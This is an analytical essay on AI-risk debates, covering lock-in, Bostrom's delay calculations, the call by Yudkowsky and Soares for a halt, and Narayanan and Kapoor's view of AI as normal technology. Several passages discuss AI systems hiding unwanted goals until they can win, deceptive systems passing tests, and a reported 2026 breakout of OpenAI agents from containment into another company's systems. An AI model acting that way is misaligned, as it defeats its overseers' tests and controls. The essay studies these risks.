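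Other deadlines exist because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve fixed terms. Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that Congress might sit around the clock during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thought this was possible but nowhere near enough. AI researchers also face a deadline, because they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. While companies still need them, researchers could jointly refuse to work for any developer that crosses certain lines.

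MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may seem too modest to justify a response.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation would have little downside if the explosion never comes. This is true of training civil servants to use AI or studying what rights AI systems should have. It is less true of slowing AI development, or of spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which they also recommend. They also suggest that starting the explosion sooner could slow it, because faster progress on algorithms now would leave fewer improvements for AI to make later. People who agree that the explosion would be too fast could therefore still disagree about whether to speed up AI research today.

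### How a decision could last for millions of years

The case for early action is strongest if some decisions will be permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) explain in detail how that could happen. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that with AGI, a dominant institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim this is feasible, but say much less about whether it is likely.

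Such an institution would have to keep its goals intact. The writers of the Bible left no record of what they would have thought about modern technology, but an institution could store a digital mind and ask it about each new dilemma. Keeping several copies protects the stored data. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about

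3 × 0.01² = 0.0003

With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about one in 100,000. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep them in many places and replace any that failed.

Copying an AI exactly doesn't guarantee that it will always behave the same way, because it has to keep learning and its goals may change. For important decisions, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and see whether they agreed. It could regularly reset its working systems to an earlier state and have other AI systems supervise them. If an idea still led its systems astray, it could forbid the idea, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

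A dominant institution would also have to survive its enemies. Its AI soldiers and officials wouldn't age, and if they were aligned they wouldn't mutiny. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that only aliens, the exhaustion of usable resources or some cosmic upheaval would then be likely to end it. They consider their arguments about storage and survival solid, but are less certain that people can align AI and prevent its values from drifting.

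The institution wouldn't need all of this at the start. It could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to find ways of lasting for centuries. MacAskill's later paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and gives it as a reason to think lasting effects are more likely than they first appear. If lock-in is gradual, there may never be a moment when everyone can see that time is running out.

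MacAskill also describes changes that could last without a world government. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of that paper, he lists the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings and lasting changes that people make to themselves. A religious believer, for example, might alter her own brain to make losing her faith nearly impossible. But the same technology could make society less stable, since people who can redesign themselves may keep doing so. MacAskill says he isn't very confident that such events will happen.

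### Why earlier attempts at permanence failed

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Karnofsky listed causes of change such as the deaths of rulers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add rebellions, new technologies that favour new values, and foreign countries that set a tempting example. They argue that advanced AI, or a single world government, could remove all of these causes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Immortal rulers alone would therefore change little, and the argument depends mostly on obedient armies and the absence of foreign rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman need to show only that most of the world's powers could set up a dominant institution if they chose to, but the turning-point claim also requires a reasonable chance that somebody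 will.

History has examples of a weaker kind of permanence. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and that Russia is still powerful largely because of it. The tsars and the Soviet government have both fallen, so the territorial gains have lasted longer than the aims of the people who made them. The first division of space might last in the same way. It would determine who was rich for a very long time but not what they did with their wealth, so it would be a smaller turning point than a lock-in of values.

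### Whether early action could make things worse

People can know that a decision will last without knowing which decision is best. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that lock-in gives people opportunities to predictably affect the far future, although preventing extinction is commonly seen as the only one. Yet he and Moorhouse admit that many major developments after 1925 were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone who tried hard. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that most people might reach similar values if they thought for long enough, in which case early choices would matter less.

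MacAskill and Moorhouse favour preparations that would help with many problems, including unforeseen ones. Examples are better forecasting tools, more competent officials and AI systems that check facts and arguments. This is sensible, but a government could want all of these without believing in an intelligence explosion. The case for the measures that are easiest to defend therefore gives little support to the turning-point claim, although it supports the claim that doing nothing is a mistake.

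Early action can also make a mistake long-lasting, since a bad treaty can last for 60 years just as a good one can. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and AI systems would look like. For example, if AI systems are conscious, a world that treats them as property might mistreat them in vast numbers. But if every copy of an AI has a vote, power goes to whichever system copies itself fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want research on which rights would be desirable, rather than as many rights as possible.

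They also suggest making early rules temporary or conditional. For example, a rule about space resources might take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. *Better Futures*, a longer work from Forethought, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. But somebody has to enforce a temporary ban and later lift it, and an authority strong enough to stop every country from launching probes might refuse to give up that power. A rule that expires unless countries renew it avoids this danger but could lapse just when competition between them is fiercest.

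Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise a similar difficulty. Society may need some lasting institutions to prevent anyone from locking in bad values. They suggest that such institutions could allow change only from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Choosing those sources would still be a very durable decision.

### How MacAskill came to work on AI

MacAskill told Wiblin that his earlier doubts about the hinge of history came from an "outside view", which starts from how unlikely such a moment is and how steady progress has been. An "inside view" starts from the mechanism behind events. For example, in early 2020, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that much steadier trends were about to break.

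He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing the two approaches, and that the inside view had led to better predictions about the pandemic, its vaccines, solar power and AI. He wished he had compared them more formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, do not share many of his views. The successes he mentions are a reason to take trends in AI capability seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether the results would be permanent.

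MacAskill also responds to his own earlier complaint that the case for the hinge of history didn't single out the present. He now argues that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress towards AGI while it lasts. That is a reason to expect fast progress in a particular decade, but it doesn't show that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live.

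MacAskill doesn't need that stronger claim to justify his new work. His earlier advice to save had an exception for unusually good opportunities, which may not last. In the paper with Moorhouse, he still leaves problems to better-informed successors when he can, and looks for opportunities that will be gone by the time those successors arrive. He has changed his mind mainly about how soon that will happen.

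In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urges the effective altruism movement, which he helped to found, to adopt a good transition to a world with AGI as part of its mission. He wants its members to study neglected subjects such as the welfare, character and persuasive power of AI systems. He told 80,000 Hours that he is confident in such early work partly because of seminars he attended in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He found them frustrating at the time and expected them to have little effect, but the ideas later became very influential.

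## Bostrom against Yudkowsky and Soares on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In February 2026 he published a paper arguing that people alive today may also lose a great deal by waiting too long for it. A few months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had called for a worldwide halt to its development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). All three think superintelligence would decide humanity's future, but they disagree about which default is deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is letting companies keep building, while Bostrom points out that people will keep dying of age and disease if nobody builds superintelligence.

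### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from three premises that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by saying that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little until the system's answers score well. Nobody chooses those numbers, and nobody understands in detail how they produce the system's behaviour. If an AI system threatens a user, its developers can train it further, but they can't find a faulty line of code and correct it the way an engineer can find the weak part of a sagging bridge.

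The second premise is that a system grown this way will not have the goals its developers intended. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. An observer who knew only what selection rewarded could hardly have predicted this. Similarly, a system rewarded for helping people might come to want something that merely accompanied the helping, like the electricity in Karnofsky's example, and later find a way to get more of it without people.

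Third, they argue that a superintelligence with such goals would win any conflict with humanity. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody who might switch the system off or build a rival. Systems with different goals would therefore tend to seek the same things, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't say how the system would win, but they don't think they need to, just as a spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves.

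The argument applies to every developer, so it doesn't matter whether the first superintelligence belongs to a careful company or a careless one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty banning advanced AI development, the large computing facilities it needs, and research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that the treaty has no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to do it safely.

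### Objections to the three premises

MacAskill criticised the comparison with evolution in a short review of the book in September 2025. He argued that developers try to control how their systems behave in new situations, whereas evolution was not directed at producing creatures that would keep maximising their offspring in new surroundings. He added that developers can test a system in thousands of situations, including ones designed to elicit bad behaviour, and look for warning signs in its internal workings.

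Yudkowsky and Soares reply that all this testing happens while the system is too weak to defeat its developers. The danger comes once it is strong enough, and nobody gets a second attempt if it behaves badly then. A capable system with unwanted goals would also have a reason to behave well until that point. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that AI systems are beginning to show the awareness of their own situation that they would need to hide such goals. Such awareness makes a passed test weaker evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that the system has bad goals.

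Developers might also use AI systems to help make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system weak enough to trust is probably too weak to solve the alignment problem, and that one strong enough to solve it is already dangerous. Their objection is convincing if alignment needs one brilliant insight, but if it needs a great deal of ordinary research, many weaker systems might do much of it.

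Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to this whole style of reasoning. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom answers that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to expect a good outcome, he should share them with the public. Amodei's objection does weaken the case for the near-certainty in the book's title, but if AI behaviour is as hard to predict as he says, there is also less reason to be confident that the next system will be safe.

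Bostrom also considers it far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and cites comments that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in reply to Soares in 2023. Christiano argued that keeping humanity alive would take only a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight concern for people might be enough. Soares thinks that a slight concern of the right kind is unlikely. An AI that cared a little about something resembling people might act on that concern in a way that does actual people no good. Even if Christiano is right, humanity would have lost control of its future, so the development of AI would still be a turning point.

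In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti cites a group of OpenAI agents that broke out of containment and into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. The incident provides some evidence for the second premise and less for the third, because the agents did something their developer hadn't wanted but didn't overpower anyone.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

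A month after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised a milder appeal. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in".

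The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, also signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the choice of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

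The signatories disagree about what the text demands. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording allows both readings because it leaves open how safe is safe enough and who would judge. The prohibition would work like a safety standard if the scientific consensus came within five years, but it would be permanent if the consensus never came.

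Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a US poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion goes beyond the poll results, because people who reject the status quo may want different things, including modest regulation.

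TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that opponents in Silicon Valley and the White House say the institute's campaigns would slow innovation and let China get ahead. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, replies that a superintelligence built in any country would threaten every country, so a national ban has to come with an international agreement. He also rejects AI companies' proposals to pace development, because building an uncontrollable system more slowly wouldn't remove the danger. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026.

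### The argument that delay costs lives

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes the opposite side in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was blocked. This equates failing to save someone with killing them. He also leaves out the possibility that AI itself will kill people. Anyone who accepts that possibility has to weigh those deaths against the deaths from delay.

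About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom weighs these deaths against the risk of building superintelligence. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person gambles for no good reason. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal.

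He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years. He then supposes that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it when

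(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Even if a launch had a 90% chance of killing everyone, people would have an average of 140 years left to live, more than three times what they have now.

In a reply to a critic, Bostrom wrote that he didn't mean to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that, given his assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and it leaves out many things that matter. The misreading is easy to make, though, because his paper lists such thresholds in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

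The threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The calculation also doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. At a 99% risk, launching now would give people an average of 14 years instead of 40, so even someone who cared only about the living would refuse to launch. Bostrom's conclusion, which he says holds even on very pessimistic assumptions, therefore fails on theirs.

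### How long it is worth waiting

People can also launch later, once research has made it safer. Bostrom's next model supposes that the risk falls by a constant percentage each year. A longer wait then makes success more likely, but fewer of today's people live to benefit from it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already below p*, waiting only makes things worse for people alive now. Applying the formula gives these delays:

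| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 22 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly, and waiting at all can be pointless if it improves slowly, unless the risk is so high that even small improvements are valuable. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

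One of Bostrom's simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average remaining life of 40 years. But about 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is less than 0.8%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. In his model, 22% of people alive today would die during a ten-year delay and lose their chance at a longer life. At today's death rate, about 8% would. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it averages 1% over the next few decades, and the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is about 23 years instead of nine. Bostrom's conclusion that optimal delays are usually short therefore depends partly on how he models death.

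He also tests how the best delay depends on people's preferences. In the same example, the best delay is 8.8 years if people value every year of life equally. If they value each later year 3% less than the one before, it grows to about 15 years, because distant centuries count for little. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, the best delay hardly changes without discounting, because 1,400 years of life is already worth so much. With the 3% discount, however, it falls to under six years, because people who discount the future don't want to wait for a better life.

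Most people also don't value a 1,400-year life at 35 times a 40-year one. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. By a typical estimate from health economics, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40, which would lower the break-even risk in the simple model from 97% to about 93%. Bostrom finds that this kind of caution lengthens the best delays but doesn't change the overall pattern.

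Giving priority to the worse off usually makes the best delay shorter. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them won't live long enough to see a safer one. One objection is that people who have reached 70 have had their share of life and the young should come first, which would favour waiting. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which a superintelligence might change. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. But his argument requires the new treatments to reach the poor, which depends on who controls the technology.

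### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before they deploy it widely. Today's safety researchers have to guess what the dangerous systems will be like. Once such a system exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects very fast progress on safety for some weeks or months, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. In his scenarios, the risk at first falls at a rate of 70% a year. Three months at that rate would cut it by 26%. Earlier research that cut the risk by 5% a year would take almost six years to achieve the same reduction. It can therefore be worth speeding up development to reach this stage sooner.

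Researchers could also use the pause to test a system. Suppose they think its chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. In Bostrom's model, the chance that a system fails a test equals its actual risk, so one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%. But this assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail. If a dangerous system can recognise a test and behave well, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety, which weakens the case for launching soon after a few passes.

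Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the harbour metaphor, since they think a superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as it existed. The OpenAI agents' escape supports them to some extent, because it shows that a system can do harm outside the company developing it before anyone releases it. Bostrom's plan works only if developers can contain the system while they study it and have enough time to do so. He acknowledges that the leading company may be only a few months ahead of its rivals. A company can use its lead to pause, but only until a competitor catches up.

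Bostrom thinks longer pauses could backfire. An early pause that seemed pointless might make people less willing to pause later. A ban that exempted national security could move AI development into the military, and a strictly enforced global ban might require something close to a police state or become permanent. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, progress might be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. He is more favourable to a limited agreement in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that they have done so. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

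### What the calculation leaves out

Haggstrom says few people have influenced his views on AI as much as Bostrom, but he finds the paper reckless. He first objects that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom says he has put aside for later work. Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. In his view, readers will remember the claim that speed saves lives, and Bostrom can answer critics that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

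In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he doesn't consider this view the whole truth. He compared it to a group in a parliament, whose position is worth knowing even if it shouldn't always win. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but even people who care mostly about the living usually regard the end of humanity as more than eight billion deaths.

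One commenter calculated how a little concern for the future would change the length of the delay, assuming an initial extinction risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year. Purely self-interested people would launch after about nine years, when the risk was still 32%. People willing to give up 10% of the best life expectancy they could get to make humanity's survival more likely would wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 16%. This modest sacrifice halves the risk, so Bostrom's short delays depend on people caring almost exclusively about themselves and others now alive.

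The same commenter compared the 97% case with a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, yet almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. If future generations matter at all, Bostrom's gamble is in one way worse, because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. His reply has some force, but in it he relies on moral considerations that his calculation leaves out.

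Haggstrom's other main objection concerns consent. A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, whereas a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people, though not of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. The available polls suggest that they don't have majority consent even in the United States. A survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, found that 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence for now. But a ban would also harm people who haven't agreed to it, including a dying patient who would gladly take the risk. Consent therefore can't settle the matter unless either development or a ban counts as the default, and the two sides disagree about which one does.

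Bostrom also assumes the medical benefits without arguing for them in detail. Critics asked why he compares superintelligence mainly with a world in which people go on ageing as before. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom considers this possibility, and calculates that if the rate of decline with age dropped by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting about ten years would at the current rate of decline. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied to the critics that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and agreed that faster progress would justify a longer wait.

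Other commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep its benefits or use it to oppress everyone else. The worst outcome in Bostrom's main calculation is a quick death. If some failed launches led to lasting servitude instead, the tolerable risk would be lower.

### Bostrom's earlier case for patience

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered delay from an impersonal standpoint, which counts everyone who might ever live. He calculated that each second of delay in settling the universe loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, which would justify a delay of ten million years.

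He noted even then that someone who counts only existing people would have to modify the conclusion. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, although their advice is nearly opposite. Bostrom still considers the impersonal standpoint important, but he has left its implications for the timing of superintelligence to future work.

The impersonal answer isn't to wait forever, because other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom mentions a model from 2021 that weighs these dangers against the risk of launching. Suppose they amount to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a successful launch would end them. The best time to launch is then when its risk has fallen to

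0.001 / (0.001 + r)

The impersonal rule has almost the same form as Bostrom's person-affecting rule, but it uses the yearly chance that humanity ends instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait under the impersonal rule is about 64 years, until the risk is below 2%. Under the person-affecting rule, it is about nine years, with a remaining risk of 32%.

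### Which course is the passive one

Under the same factual assumptions, these models put the best delay at nine years if only the living count and at 64 years if future generations count too. Someone who counts only the living would therefore see a 60-year halt as negligent, and someone who counts future generations would say the same of launching after nine years.

People who share a moral standpoint can disagree just as widely about the facts. If the risk today is 50% and research lowers it by only 1% a year, people who care only about the living gain nothing by waiting. If the risk is 99% and falls just as slowly, they should wait 36 years. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt therefore depends on a very high risk that research won't quickly reduce, not on longtermism. This is why they hope for more intelligent researchers as well as more time.

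Nobody has measured either number well. In Bostrom's model, a halt is valuable because people use the time to make superintelligence safer. If the risk is 50%, a halt without safety research lets people die and gains them nothing. At 99%, even a halt without that research is better for the living than an immediate launch, but they will still die of old age unless someone finds a way to make superintelligence safe or to treat ageing without it.

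## Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's main effects on the economy and society to take decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about when to build superintelligence, but unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, all three expect it to decide humanity's future.

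Narayanan and Kapoor expect a great deal from AI, though the word "normal" leads some readers to think otherwise. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a statement they wrote with the *AI 2027* team, they say AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. That revolution was a turning point by any ordinary standard. But they reject the idea that choices made in the next few years will settle the long-run future. If AI changes society slowly, through many separate decisions about where to use it, people have time to notice mistakes and correct them. They make no claim about the more distant future. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

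### Why better AI changes the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people call "AI progress": methods, such as large language models; the applications that companies build with them; and adoption, in which people start to use the applications and change how they work. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from programming. A language model is a method, and a code editor that uses it is an application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone might have software tailored to them.

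Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Research on methods can slow down when everyone works on the same popular ideas, as happened when the field neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, but they say their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI does good or harm mainly once people use it.

Applications have to be reliable, and often developers can test this only by using them in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repetition, as better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Other applications need knowledge that an organisation has never written down, or need experiments on people, and societies are right to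 limit such experiments.

Adoption can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. Hospitals have good reason to be careful about newer ones. The software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

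Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and gave workers more autonomy, which required different hiring and training.

The comparison has a limit, since an AI system might help a company reorganise itself, which a dynamo couldn't do for a factory. That would remove some of the delay but probably not all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The people in charge would have to agree on a replacement, which a more intelligent machine can't do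 for them.

### Intelligence and power

Slow adoption would be little protection against a machine that could take over the world as soon as it existed, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about intelligence. They think the important question is how much power AI gives to whom, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their remote ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI systems should be compared with people who also have AI.

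In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people could lose control of AI in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they concentrate on giving the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing but want to limit the power that comes with it. They say companies can monitor their systems, give each one only the access it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect this oversight to take up a growing share of human work.

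Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess, where speed gives computers such an advantage that a human partner adds almost nothing. So they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

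Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human forecasting has reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because they think human ability depends on tools and training, which keep improving. Counting tools as part of human ability makes their prediction harder to test unless they also specify how much AI the human forecasters may use.

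Some evidence already counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that tests with charitable donations prove little, since people often give willingly. Their exact prediction may still be right, but AI has beaten trained people at a similar task.

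Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero once people know more. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Alexander objects to giving such risks a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on them, but their comparison is too reassuring, because AI could become more dangerous while people study it, and an asteroid doesn't become more dangerous while astronomers measure it.

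They also expect businesses to catch dangerous systems early. If a robot steals paperclips in order to fetch them quickly, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with something important. A deceptive system might pass such trials, but they consider deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. This fits poorly with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But better security at the company under attack is the kind of defence they recommend.

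### What companies have gained so far

Narayanan and Kapoor had figures only up to 2024 when they wrote their essay. In August of that year, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875%, equivalent to about 15 extra minutes of work for each hour of use. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of AI's effect unless we also know how much they use it.

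Newer figures also suggest slow adoption. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate, AI would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, though, and the share of firms doesn't show how heavily each one uses AI.

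Large companies are moving faster, at least with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The extra use may not have paid off yet, as with electricity in its first decades. Or it may have increased profits at firms that already reported some effect, which wouldn't change this figure.

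Programming is one of the fields where AI is most capable. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found a rise of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, with no matching rise in downloads. An illustration shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that coding was 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before. Releases would then come faster by a factor of

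1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

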